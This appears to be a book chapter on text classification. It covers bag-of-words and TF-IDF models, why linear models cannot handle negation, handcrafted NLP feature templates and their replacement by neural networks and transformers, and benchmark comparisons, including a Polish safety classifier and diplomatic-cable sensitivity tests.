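N is the number of texts in the collection, here two. "Zip" occurs in both reviews, so its value is log(2/2) = 0. Each of the other words occurs in one review, so a single use has a value of log(2/1) = 0.69. The last column of the table gives invented weights for a linear model.

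| Word | Count, "Good coat, good zip" | Count, "Bad zip, slow refund" | TF-IDF, "Good coat, good zip" | TF-IDF, "Bad zip, slow refund" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | +1 |
| coat | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| zip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −1.5 |
| slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −1 |
| refund | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| Score | +2 | −3 | +1.39 | −2.08 | |

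Logistic regression with a constant of zero turns the scores from the plain counts into an 88% chance that the first review is positive and a 5% chance that the second is, a calculation anyone can check.

*Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002) tested this approach on 1,400 film reviews, half of them positive. Two graduate students first listed words that they thought would reveal a reviewer's opinion. Counting the words on their lists classified 58% and 64% of the reviews correctly. Methods that learned a weight for each of 16,165 words reached 80% to 83% when they recorded only whether each word occurred. A bag of words can therefore carry a lot of information about a long review, but it works less well on short phrases.

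### Why no weight for "not" can be right

A linear model gives "not" one weight, n, and adds it wherever the word occurs. Write s("good") for the score of the text "good". Then

s("not good") − s("good") = n

s("not bad") − s("bad") = n

No single weight n for "not" can make "not good" score lower than "good" and "not bad" score higher than "bad", because the first requires a negative n and the second a positive one. If n is −2, the weights in the table give "not good" a sensible score of −1, but "not bad" gets −3.5, which is lower than the −1.5 for "bad". More training data can't fix this, and neither can TF-IDF, which only multiplies each column by a fixed positive number.

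The wheat fields had the same pattern: the effect of the variety depended on the soil, and a pair term or a small tree solved the problem. With reviews, pair terms and small trees help only partly. "The zip is good, not bad" and "The zip is bad, not good" contain the same words, so they have the same bag of words. Any model that receives only the bag, even a deep network, must give both reviews the same score.

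### Longer runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters, used as a feature. With two-word features, the model can score all four phrases correctly. If "not" has a weight of 0, the pair "not good" a weight of −2, and the pair "not bad" a weight of +2.5, then "not good" scores 1 − 2 = −1 and "not bad" scores −1.5 + 2.5 = +1.

Word pairs miss the negation in "not a very good film". The pairs are "not a", "a very", "very good" and "good film", and none contains both "not" and "good", so a model with these features would probably classify the phrase as praise. The four-word feature "not a very good" would catch it, but "not an especially good film" would need another feature.

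A person might write a rule to handle negation. Pang and colleagues attached a NOT_ tag to every word between a negation word and the next punctuation mark, which turns "good" in "not a good coat" into the separate feature "NOT_good". *An Improved Text Sentiment Classification Model Using TF-IDF and Next Word Negation* (2018) tags only the next word, so it tags "a" and leaves "good" unchanged. But Pang and colleagues' rule makes a mistake in "I can't fault this excellent coat", where it turns "excellent" into "NOT_excellent".

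Even when a rule correctly identifies the negated word, it also needs a way to adjust that word's sentiment score. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes early systems that reversed the score or shifted it by a fixed amount. Later work cited in the survey found both methods inaccurate. Negation tends to make positive words mildly negative, but it makes negative words less negative without making them positive. One remedy is to give each word a separate score for negated contexts, but this works only for words that occur often enough after a negation.

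In the film reviews, removing the NOT_ tag made almost no difference. Adding word pairs to single words didn't help either (82.7% against 82.9% for the support vector machine), and pairs alone were clearly worse (77.1%). Negation can still mislead the model, but a long review contains so many other clues that a few misread phrases rarely change the sign of the total. Some tasks hardly need word order, but in a one-line review or a search for one specific fact, a single misread phrase can change the result.

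The number of possible n-grams also grows quickly with their length, so a dataset contains a smaller share of the longer ones. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000² = 400 million pairs and 20,000³ = 8 trillion triples. A shop's 100,000 reviews of 100 words each would contain fewer than 10 million of either, even if none repeated. That is at most 2.5% of the possible pairs and about one in 800,000 of the possible triples.

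Most of the missing combinations are nonsense such as "refund the of", so these shares exaggerate the difficulty. But many sensible phrases are also missing, or occur only once or twice, too few times to estimate a weight. Pang and colleagues kept only the 16,165 most frequent pairs, each occurring at least seven times. Each n-gram is a separate column, so nothing the model learns about "not remotely waterproof" carries over to "not at all waterproof". A sum with millions of terms is also too long to be transparent.

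### Where handwritten features break

Negation is only one way context changes what a word contributes. In each of the following cases, a person can think of a feature that helps, but it soon fails on ordinary sentences.

Many words have several senses. "I love this movie" expresses an opinion, while "this is a love story" only names a genre. Pang and colleagues tagged each word with its part of speech, which separates the verb "love" from the noun. Accuracy rose slightly for one of their three methods, fell for another and stayed the same for the third. A "light coat" may be pale or thin, and part of speech can't separate these senses because "light" is an adjective in both. A dictionary could list both senses, but choosing between them requires the context.

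A word can also be praise in one context and criticism in another without changing its sense. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney notes that "unpredictable" is bad when it describes a car's steering but good when it describes a film's plot. His system therefore scored two-word phrases such as "unpredictable plot" by whether web pages used them more often near "excellent" or near "poor". It classified 84% of 75 car reviews correctly but only 66% of 120 film reviews, where guessing would get half right.

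Turney's explanation is that good parts usually make a good car, but an evil character doesn't necessarily make a film bad. For example, the phrase "more evil" scored strongly negative, though it came from a five-star review of *The Matrix*. The phrases also exclude any adjective separated from its noun, as in "the steering felt heavy and, on wet roads, unpredictable".

Word order often determines who did what to whom. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" have the same bag of words. The obvious feature to add is the noun before the verb, which identifies the rescuer in both sentences. But in the passive sentence "the author was saved by the lawyer", that noun is the person rescued. A rule for "was … by" handles this sentence but labels the river as the rescuer in "the author was saved by the river", where "by the river" may only give the location.

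Related words can be far apart. In "The jacket that replaced the cheap, badly made one I sent back last winter is excellent", all the complaints concern a different jacket. A feature built from three or four neighbouring words can't connect "jacket" with "excellent", which is 14 words later. Sentences far apart in a review can also be related. Pang and colleagues found many reviews that build up an expectation and then overturn it, such as one that lists reasons why a film should be brilliant before saying that it fails. In their tests, marking whether each word came from the first quarter, the middle or the last quarter of the review made little difference, perhaps because reviewers put their verdicts in different places.

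Readers need knowledge of the world to interpret some pronouns. In "The laptop wouldn't go into the sleeve because it was too thick", "it" is the laptop, but if the last word is changed to "narrow", "it" is the sleeve. A rule that picks the nearest earlier noun gets the first sentence wrong, and a rule that picks the subject gets the second wrong. The right answer depends on knowing that thick things don't fit into narrow ones. Somebody could write that fact down, but the list of such facts would be endless.

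Reviewers can use words of praise ironically to complain, as in "Great, another zip that lasted a whole week". Recognising the irony requires knowing how long a zip should last, since a phone battery that lasted a whole week would deserve the praise. Other complaints contain no negative words, such as "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which Pang and colleagues quote. After looking at word counts, they added question marks and exclamation marks to a list of negative signs. The list reached 69% accuracy, better than either student's list. But question marks also appear in praise, as in "Want a coat that lasts? Buy this one".

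Paraphrase is the reverse problem, because different words can mean the same thing. "The shop refused a refund" and "they wouldn't give me my money back" share no informative word. A synonym list could equate "refund" with "money back", but matching the sentences also requires equating "refused" with "wouldn't give" and identifying "they" as the shop. Shared words are also an unreliable sign of shared meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, give the example of flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York, two phrases with the same words but different meanings.

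A researcher can add a rule to handle any one of these examples, but such rules need exceptions, and the cases can occur together, as in an ironic sentence with a negation and a pronoun. *Deep Learning for Economists* (Dell, 2024) describes how a researcher who writes rules for text ends up coding exceptions to the exceptions, and how the finished rules rarely work on a different collection of texts.

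### How attention uses context

A transformer, the deep network design behind current language models, starts with a list of numbers for each word, plus information about the word's position. At this stage, apart from its position, "good" has the same numbers in every sentence. Attention is the step that changes them according to the other words. Each layer multiplies every word's numbers by three learned matrices to produce three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight of word j in the update of word i is

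weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products, and d is the length of each list. The weights for word i add up to 1. The layer multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results to word i's numbers.

Suppose that, for the word "good" in "not a very good film", qᵢ · kⱼ / √d is 2 for "not", 1 for "very", 1 for "good", and 0 for "a" and "film". The formula gives "not" a weight of 0.50, "very" and "good" 0.18 each, and the other two 0.07 each. For simplicity, each word has just two numbers, one for praise and one for negation. "Good" starts as (1, 0), and the values are (1, 0) for "good", (0, 1) for "not" and (0, 0) for the rest. After the update, "good" is (1.18, 0.50). "Bad", starting from (−1, 0), would become (−1.18, 0.50) in the same position.

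The rest of the layer is a small ordinary network that can reverse the first number whenever the second is high. This lowers "good" and raises "bad", which no single weight for "not" could do. The words "a" and "very" in between make no difference because attention compares every pair of words directly.

The network avoids the counting problem by using the same set of matrices for all words instead of storing a weight for each combination. If training has given "waterproof" numbers similar to those of other words of praise, the same calculation can handle "not remotely waterproof" even if the phrase never occurred in the training texts. A table of pairs would need 400 million numbers. In BERT, an early transformer with 768 numbers per word, the three matrices in each layer hold about 1.8 million, whatever the vocabulary size.

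The drawback is that the features no longer have names. The two numbers in the example stood for praise and negation only because they were defined that way. BERT recalculates its 768 numbers at each of 12 layers, and every layer has 12 attention heads, parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own matrices. Printing the attention weights can show that "good" drew heavily on "not", but not what the network did with that information.

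Researchers can recover some of it through experiments. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 94 sentences like the one about the lawyer and the author, and rewrote each with the roles swapped or in the passive. They then compared the internal numbers that four models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon) produced for these sentences. Sentences with the same grammar had similar numbers even when the roles were reversed, which did not match how people judged their similarity. The team found little evidence of the roles in any group of those numbers, but some attention heads tracked the roles reliably. These are older models trained only to predict words, so newer ones may differ. Still, the result shows that a network can use a distinction without storing it where a reader would expect to find it.

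### Tests of word order

PAWS consists of 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. Zhang and colleagues produced them by swapping words within a sentence or by translating it into German and back. People then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. In the part based on Wikipedia, 44.2% of the pairs have the same meaning, so a program that always answers "no" would be correct about 55.8% of the time. A bag of words with added word pairs scored the same 55.8% after training, while BERT scored 90.4%.

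Another network in the comparison used attention between the two sentences but ignored word order, and scored only 57.1%. Its score rose to 68.6% when the team gave it representations that reflected the surrounding words. Attention therefore needs information about order, which is why a transformer adds position information to each word at the start.

Suitable training examples mattered as much as the model's design. The team also trained models on ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, where sentences with the same words usually mean the same thing. BERT was 90.5% accurate on these pairs but only 33.5% on scrambled ones. Training on about 12,000 scrambled examples raised its accuracy on scrambled pairs to 85.0%. The same training raised the bag-of-words model's accuracy only from 29.0% to 30.0%, so it couldn't learn the distinction even from examples that showed it.

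Newer transformers have nearly solved PAWS. *EuroBERT* (2025) reports 96.2% for its largest model on the English part of PAWS-X, a multilingual version. The original human raters agreed with the majority on about 97.5% of the word-swapped Wikipedia pairs left after the team removed unclear ones.

### Tests of negation

Progress on negation has been slower. NevIR, a test for search systems, uses pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, with one question suited to each passage. A system passes only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions, so random ranking passes 25% of the time. A system that ignores the negation can do worse than chance, because it will tend to prefer the same passage for both questions and so fail the pair. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiments, in which most systems had scored at or below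 chance. Language models that reorder a whole list of passages did best, though still worse than people.

In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 1,363 of these pairs. A search system that combined three methods passed 10.8% of them. When the language model Qwen3-14B regraded the top 20 passages for each question, the share rose to 59.0%.

Two of the search system's three methods used learned representations, and 70% of its score came from comparing one list of numbers for the question with one for the passage. So a learned representation can lose a negation, as word counts can, if a network compresses the whole passage into one list before it receives the question. Qwen processed the question and passage together, which lets attention compare their words.

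Current language models often mishandle the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model (40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna). People rarely ask such questions, so these rates don't show how often the models would misread a review.

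Most models tested in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) were almost perfect on positive prompts, but all were much worse on negated ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also changes sharply when the negation is a prefix, as in "unlikely", instead of the word "not".

Yoon and colleagues traced the cause of these failures inside several open models. In a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, "not" affected the answer mostly through other words, such as "the capital of", and then weakened the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid". When the model gave "Madrid" a very high probability, this weakening was often too small to change the answer. Extra training that required larger corrections for high-probability answers reduced the failures.

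Unlike the fault in Gemma, the linear model's failure cannot be fixed by training, but it is much easier to find. Anyone who reads the model's weights can see that "not bad" will score below "bad" without running it on any reviews. Finding the fault in Gemma took a large set of test questions and experiments on its internal numbers.

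## How features for language were engineered by hand, and what replaced them

A word's role depends on its neighbours, and from the 1990s until about 2014 most systems handled this with feature templates, patterns with blanks such as "the previous word is ___". A computer filled in the blanks from labelled sentences, and each filled-in template became a yes-or-no feature with its own weight.

### Templates for words, names and roles

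Part-of-speech tagging gives every word a grammatical label such as noun, verb or adjective. A dictionary isn't enough to determine the label, since a word like "light" can be any of the three. In *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging* (1996), Ratnaparkhi tagged Wall Street Journal articles using feature templates for the current word, the two words on each side and the two preceding tags. For words that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, spelling templates replaced the current-word template.

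One of these rare words is "well-heeled", in "the stories about well-heeled communities and developers". It produces 15 features:

| Template | Features for "well-heeled" |
|---|---|
| Each of the two words before | about, stories |
| Each of the two words after | communities, and |
| Previous tag | preposition |
| Previous two tags together | plural noun + preposition |
| First one to four letters | w, we, wel, well |
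| Last one to four letters | d, ed, led, eled |
| Contains a hyphen | yes |

Every feature has a separate weight for each tag it occurred with. The tagger multiplies the weights of the active features for each possible tag, then rescales the products into probabilities. Multiplying weights is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the tagger computes a weighted sum like logistic regression, with many more terms. The tagger labeled 96.6% of words correctly.

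In *Feature-Rich Part-of-Speech Tagging with a Cyclic Dependency Network* (2003), Toutanova, Klein and colleagues raised tagging accuracy to 97.24%. They added templates for the following tags and for pairs of neighbouring words, and allowed prefixes and suffixes of up to ten letters. Their most useful new feature for unfamiliar words was a crude detector of company names, which looked for a capitalised word with "Co." or "Inc." within the next three words. The final tagger had 460,552 features, about one for every two words of training text.

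Named-entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes the features the leading systems used. The winner of a 2003 contest used words, prefixes, suffixes, part-of-speech tags, phrase boundaries, a large list of known names, and the output of two other name recognisers. The runner-up's F1 score fell from 88.3% to 86.8% without its list of names.

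Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, as in "the author was saved by the lawyer". Most of its features came from a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. They included whether a phrase comes before or after the verb, the phrase's main word, the path through the tree from the phrase to the verb, and whether the verb is active or passive. Knowing that the verb is passive lets a model learn that the author in this example is the person saved. Collobert and colleagues observe that researchers had designed more features for more complex tasks.

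### From 25 templates to millions of features

Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on. In "He has good control", both "He" and "control" depend on "has", and "good" depends on "control". One common type of parser reads from left to right and keeps unfinished words in a stack. At each step it either moves the next word onto the stack, or links the top two words and removes the dependent one. *A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks* (Chen and Manning, 2014) lists 25 typical feature templates for choosing the step.

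Suppose "good" is on top of the pile, "has" is below it, and "control" comes next. The parser should move "control" onto the pile, because it can't attach "good" to its noun until both are there. One template combines the tag of the second word on the pile, the top word itself, and the tag of the next word. Here it gives "verb + good + noun". In "He has bad control" it would give "verb + bad + noun", which is a separate feature with its own weight. The training data has 45 tags and 44,352 different words, so this template alone allows about 90 million features (45 × 44,352 × 45).

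Only combinations that occur in the training text receive weights. The parser takes two steps per word, so 950,000 words of training text give 1.9 million steps. At 25 templates per step, that makes up to 47.5 million filled-in patterns. Many are repeats, and according to the slides for Chen and Manning's paper, such templates typically produce one to ten million distinct features. Some parsers had more than 300 templates.

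The combinations were necessary. Chen and Manning's test parser linked 88.0% of words correctly with all 25 templates, 82.7% without the three-part templates, and 76.9% with only single-word templates.

### What the templates cost

The most visible drawback of handcrafted features was the expert time they took. Collobert and colleagues describe choosing features by linguistic intuition, then trial and error, and the gains could be tiny. When Ratnaparkhi added special features for 29 words that his tagger often got wrong, accuracy on development data rose from 96.43% to 96.49%. Experts also overlooked useful features. Almost no parser had a template combining the top word on the pile with the word after next, although a link between those two words can mean that the top word must stay on the pile.

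Engineers had to redo much of the work for each task and language. A feature that checks for "Inc." helps with business news but not with film reviews, and one that checks for the ending "-ed" doesn't help with Chinese.

Many features came from the output of earlier programs and included their mistakes. Toutanova and colleagues' tagger got every word right in only 56% of sentences, so a parser that relied on it would receive at least one wrong tag in the other 44%. The best role labeller used six parse trees per sentence, presumably so that one tree could make up for errors in another. With a single tree, its F1 on validation data fell from 77.4% to 74.8%.

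The models also became too large to read, even though they were still weighted sums. Reading 460,552 weights at one per second would take 128 hours. The features also overlap, so "well-heeled" activates "d", "ed", "led" and "eled" together, and the weight on "ed" means little without the other three.

### One network design for four tasks

Collobert and colleagues tried to avoid nearly all of this. They tested one network design on part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition, semantic role labelling and chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases. The network received only lower-case words and a feature recording how each had been capitalised.

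The network represented each of the 100,000 most common words as a list of 50 numbers, which were adjusted during training. To tag a word, it joined the lists for that word and its two neighbours on each side, passed them through a layer of 300 units, and scored every possible tag. It also learned scores for which tags tend to follow which. To label semantic roles, where the verb may be far from the word being tagged, the network took in the whole sentence and each word's distance from the verb.

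Trained only on labelled text, the network scored below the feature-based systems on all four tasks. Many words occurred too rarely for training to set the 50 numbers that represented them well. For example, the words with numbers closest to those of "France" included "persuade" and "blackstock".

The team therefore trained a network on unlabelled text first. It had to score a real stretch of 11 words higher than a copy with a different word in the middle:

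loss = max(0, 1 − score of real text + score of altered text)

For example, "the zip broke within a week" should score at least 1 point higher than "the zip purple within a week". If the scores are 2.3 and 1.8, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts each word's list of numbers to widen the gap. Words that fit the same contexts end up with similar lists. After four weeks of training on Wikipedia, the closest words to "France" were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". The team then added Reuters news, for a total of 852 million words, trained for three more weeks, and used the resulting lists as the starting point for each task.

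| Task | Feature-based system | Network, labelled text only | Network, after unlabelled text | Network with handcrafted features | Features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 97.24% | 96.37% | 97.20% | 97.29% | last two letters |
| Chunking (F1) | 94.29% | 90.33% | 93.63% | 94.32% | part-of-speech tags |
| Named entities (F1) | 89.31% | 81.47% | 88.67% | 89.59% | list of 8,000 names |
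| Semantic roles (F1) | 77.92% | 70.99% | 74.15% | 76.06% | one parse tree |

With the unlabelled text, the network came within 0.7 points of its rivals on three tasks. In a section titled "The Temptation", the team then restored some handcrafted features, and the network overtook its rivals on those three tasks.

The network's leads are small. In tagging, its lead of 0.05 points is about 65 words in a test set of 129,654, well within the margin of error. Collobert and colleagues also chose the systems for comparison and excluded, for example, those that used extra labelled data. The best published scores they list are 97.33% for tagging and 95.23% for chunking, both higher than the network's. On semantic roles, the network still scored lower than the comparison system, but that system used six parse trees. When each used one, the network scored 75.4% on validation data and the other system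 74.8%.

The network roughly matched the feature-based systems, took far less work per task and ran much faster. One version, which predicted its own phrase boundaries instead of using a parse tree, labelled the roles in the test set in 51 seconds, compared with 6,253 for the feature-based system, though its F1 was 75.5%. Each task had its own trained network, but the networks shared a design and a starting point. Training one network on several tasks together made little difference to the scores.

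The team also tested whether a linear model, which computes a weighted sum, could do as well with the same word lists. With the lists fixed, it tagged 96.7% of words correctly, against 97.1% for the full network. On semantic roles, its F1 was only 59.1%, against 72.2% for the network. Part of that gap arose because the linear model used only nearby words, but the learned word lists clearly did not make a linear model sufficient for this harder task.

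### A parser without templates, and then transformers

Chen and Manning applied the same idea to parsing. Their template-based parser spent more than 95% of its time assembling features and looking them up in a table of several million. Their neural parser instead takes 48 items from the current state (18 words, their tags and 12 link labels) and replaces each with a list of 50 numbers. Each of 200 units then calculates a weighted sum of all these numbers and cubes it. Cubing provides the combinations that templates used to supply. For example, (a + b + c)³ contains the term 6abc, which depends on all three inputs.

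| Parser | Words linked correctly | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Manning's own template parser | 89.7% | 51 |
| MaltParser (templates, optimised for speed) | 89.9% | 560 |
| MSTParser (templates, compares whole trees) | 92.0% | 12 |
| Neural parser | 92.0% | 1,013 |

The network's word lists alone hold about 2.2 million numbers. As in a transformer, the parser handles words with similar numbers in similar ways, so what it learns from "good control" can carry over to "bad control".

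The speed came partly from calculating the products for common words in advance, which made the parser eight to ten times faster. Without that step, it would parse roughly 100 to 130 sentences per second, about twice as many as the pair's own template parser but far fewer than MaltParser.

Some of the work was still done by hand. Chen and Manning chose the 48 positions themselves, and the English tags came from Toutanova and colleagues' feature-based tagger. Leaving out the tags lowered the score by about 1.7 points.

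Later networks removed most of that too. By 2017, some parsers used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word in both directions, and needed only a handful of positions. Pretrained transformers such as BERT then replaced each word's fixed list of numbers with one that depends on the sentence. Developers still train such models in two stages, first on unlabelled text and then on labelled examples of the task.

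The tasks themselves now matter much less. In *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Suvanto (2025) reports that taggers of all the main types reach about 97% on standard tests, and that many researchers consider the problem solved. Networks that go straight from text to a final answer often don't need tags. In 2026, a shop that wants to know who refused a refund can ask a language model without first running a tagger, a parser and a role labeller.

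### What people could still find and fix

Collobert and colleagues expected the objection that their field was throwing away years of expertise. They replied that no single task covers all of language understanding, so features that serve only one task are not worth pursuing, though they acknowledged that their networks relied heavily on earlier work. Their reply doesn't address the loss of a way to explain errors. Nobody could read a whole feature-based model, but a person could often trace one of its errors to a named cause.

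Ratnaparkhi added special features for the word "about" and found that errors on it rose from 110 to 120. This happened because the usual tag for "about" changed from one annotator to the next, as he found by plotting the training labels. Toutanova and colleagues noticed that a simple tagger made 87 errors on phrases such as "as far as", while their final model, with templates for the surrounding words and tags, made six.

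Burges, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, wanted to keep this ability to correct a system without causing new errors elsewhere. At Microsoft, they built a program that let an English speaker teach it language patterns, with help from a dictionary of related words. They used it to detect whether people talking to the assistant Cortana wanted to buy something. The model fitted on one page and matched a statistical system on a thousand utterances. But it had to detect only one intention, and the comparison predates pretrained transformers.

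Suvanto tested readable methods against more recent networks. For tagging, the thesis introduces two sets of difficult sentences, such as "These cucumbers pickle very well". On one set of 2,227 sentences, four older taggers got between 47% and 67% of the target words right, and a deep network got 87%. These figures can't be compared with the usual 97%, because they count only one word per sentence and the team chose sentences that the older taggers found hard. The network wasn't used to select the sentences, so its score is the fairest sign that tagging isn't quite solved, though words that confuse four taggers are probably harder than average for the network too.

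A program then generated readable rules from the taggers' mistakes on the other set. One candidate rule came from "she started to laugh", where a tagger had labeled "laugh" a noun. The rule changes the tag to verb if the three preceding words are a pronoun, a word ending in "-ed", and "to", in that order. The program discarded rules that rarely applied or caused too many errors. The table gives accuracy on the target words, excluding ambiguous sentences.

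| Tagger | Sentences that produced the rules, before and after | Other sentences, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brill (rules) | 51.6%, 82.7% | 46.5%, 50.4% |
| Stanford (weighted features) | 83.6%, 93.4% | 68.6%, 70.3% |
| Deep network | 94.6%, 97.0% | 88.5%, 88.8% |

Most of the improvement did not carry over to other sentences. The rules were easy to read but, like the templates, too specific. Suvanto presents them as a proof of concept and expects more training sentences to help.

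The results for text classification are stronger. Suvanto's classifier adds up one weight per n-gram and calls a film review positive if the total is zero or more. On a standard set of 50,000 reviews, half of them for testing, it was 89.5% accurate. It did better on reviews in which it had weights for more of the n-grams, so Suvanto trained a second set of weights on about 25 million reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The final model averages the two weights for n-grams in both sets and uses the new weight for n-grams found only in the larger set. This raised accuracy to 92.5%. Adding part-of-speech tags as features helped little or not at all.

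| Task | Older methods | Suvanto's classifier | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 87.3–91.2% | 92.5% | 86.0–96.5% |
| Spoken or written sentence | 83.4–92.7% | 95.3% | 93.1–97.3% |

The classifier beat some of the networks, but it misclassified 7.5% of film reviews, while the best network misclassified 3.5%. About 2.9% of the test labels are wrong, so the best network was close to the limit of what the test can measure. The classifier also needed over a thousand times as many labelled reviews as the original training set, and few tasks have that much labelled data.

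Suvanto calls the classifier fully interpretable, which is true of a single prediction because a reader can see what every phrase in a review contributed. One positive review contained a sentence beginning "Camera work stinks", which scored −9.46 and made the classifier label the whole review negative. The extra training data raised the score to −6.92, and the classifier then labeled the review correctly. But the full list of n-grams is as unreadable as the feature-based taggers, so a person can only check its predictions one at a time.

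## Language tasks where simple word features stay close to transformers

Suvanto's film-review classifier came within four points of the best network, but only with about 25 million extra labelled reviews. On some other tasks, word counts come about as close with far fewer examples, mostly because word choice indicates much of the answer.

### Unsafe prompts and diplomatic cables

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a safety classifier that flags Polish texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish transformer with 124 million weights, on about 26,000 texts. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to TF-IDF values for single words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters. Fitting the regression takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

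On validation texts from the same sources, the simple model had a macro F1 (the average of the five categories' F1 scores) of 0.868, against 0.911 for HerBERT. The gap was wider in micro F1 (0.88 against 0.96), which pools all the decisions so that common categories count for more. Both models' scores are probably slightly inflated, since the team also used the validation texts to choose settings.

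The team then tried 520 prompts from an outside collection. Most of these order a chatbot to produce something harmful, while most of the training texts were statements. Macro F1 fell to 0.462 for the simple model and 0.496 for HerBERT. This small gap is less informative than it seems because vulgarity counts for a fifth of the average, though only a handful of the prompts are vulgar and about 97% carry the crime label. When the team used part of the collection to set HerBERT's cut-offs, its macro F1 on the rest rose to 0.699, but with those cut-offs it flagged every safe text as crime. The team didn't adjust the simple model in this way, so it is unknown how the two would compare under equal treatment.

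In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested models on 16,000 US diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks, about half of them restricted by the officials who wrote them. A support vector machine using TF-IDF values had an F1 of 86.95%, compared with 89.33% for BERT. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 86.51%, slightly below the support vector machine.

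The support vector machine found as many of the sensitive cables as BERT (86.7% each) and was worse only in precision. For every 1,000 sensitive cables, it would raise about 128 false alarms, compared with about 73 for BERT. But BERT was at a disadvantage because it received at most 256 word pieces per cable, and more than half of the sensitive cables are longer. The exact size of BERT's lead is also uncertain, because the reported confidence interval of 3.55 to 5.14 points doesn't contain the 2.38-point lead in the results.

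*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports that classifiers using TF-IDF word counts even outperformed a fine-tuned transformer with 421 million weights, averaging 89.9% on six tasks against the transformer's 84.2%. This is weak evidence, though. Each simple classifier was fitted to its own task, while two of the six tasks were outside the transformer's training. Language models also labelled the texts, and because the texts all came from one generator, they may use words more regularly than people do.

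### Topics

An article about basketball contains many words that seldom occur in articles about banking, and each is a clue to the topic. If eleven independent clues each point to the right one of two topics 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. The gain is smaller with real words because they are less independent. "Team" and "coach", for example, tend to occur together. Still, a long article's topic can be identified without word order. Negation also matters little, because an article about a team that did not win is still about sport.

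*Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies on five common topic classification datasets. Some of the figures appear to come from earlier papers, so the conditions may differ.

| Collection | TF-IDF | BERT-large | Mistakes per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.6% | 95.7% | 104 against 43 |
| New York Times | 88.2% | 94.8% | 118 against 52 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 97.4% | 99.4% | 26 against 6 |
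| Reuters, 8 topics | 93.7% | 98.3% | 63 against 17 |
| Reuters, 52 topics | 87.0% | 94.3% | 131 against 57 |

Models that use word counts score 2 to 7 points below transformers, but they make two to four times as many mistakes. Whether that counts as close depends on how much a mistake matters.

These results also depend on having plenty of labelled texts. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, trained simple models on only about 200 texts per task. They compared them with large language models that received the category names but no examples. The main task was to assign one of 14 topics to each public comment on where Germany should store nuclear waste. The middle column below shows results for a linear model whose input is a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a pretrained network computes for each text.

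| Task | Linear model, word counts | Linear model, sentence embedding | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German comments, 14 topics | 43% | 57% | 51% |
| AG News, 4 topics | 65% | 83% | 88% |
| Emotion, 6 kinds | 36% | 59% | 61% |
| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 36% | 43% | 68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, positive or negative | 59% | 79% | 91% |

Language models clearly perform best on the two sentiment tasks. The Rotten Tomatoes texts are single sentences, so they contain few other clues to make up for a misread phrase. Zschache and Hartwig point out that the language models may have seen some of these public benchmarks during training. But the models tested, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, are now old, and current ones would probably do at least as well.

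On the German comments, the embedding model performed best, but its 768 inputs have no names, so it isn't transparent. At the measured rates, classifying a million comments would take about 257 kilowatt-hours with the best language model and 0.6 with the embedding model. The word-count model used too little energy for the team to measure precisely.

On AG News, word counts reach 65% with 200 training articles and about 90% with the full training set. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) also notes that simple word features do worse when labelled texts are few or some classes are rare, although logistic regression on TF-IDF beat several models related to BERT in an earlier study.

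Specialised subjects don't necessarily favour language models. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, predicted which articles belong in literature reviews on 15 classes of drugs. They expected this to be hard to do with word counts, because the relevant and irrelevant articles are often about the same subject. Few articles are relevant, so they measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of articles that are relevant.

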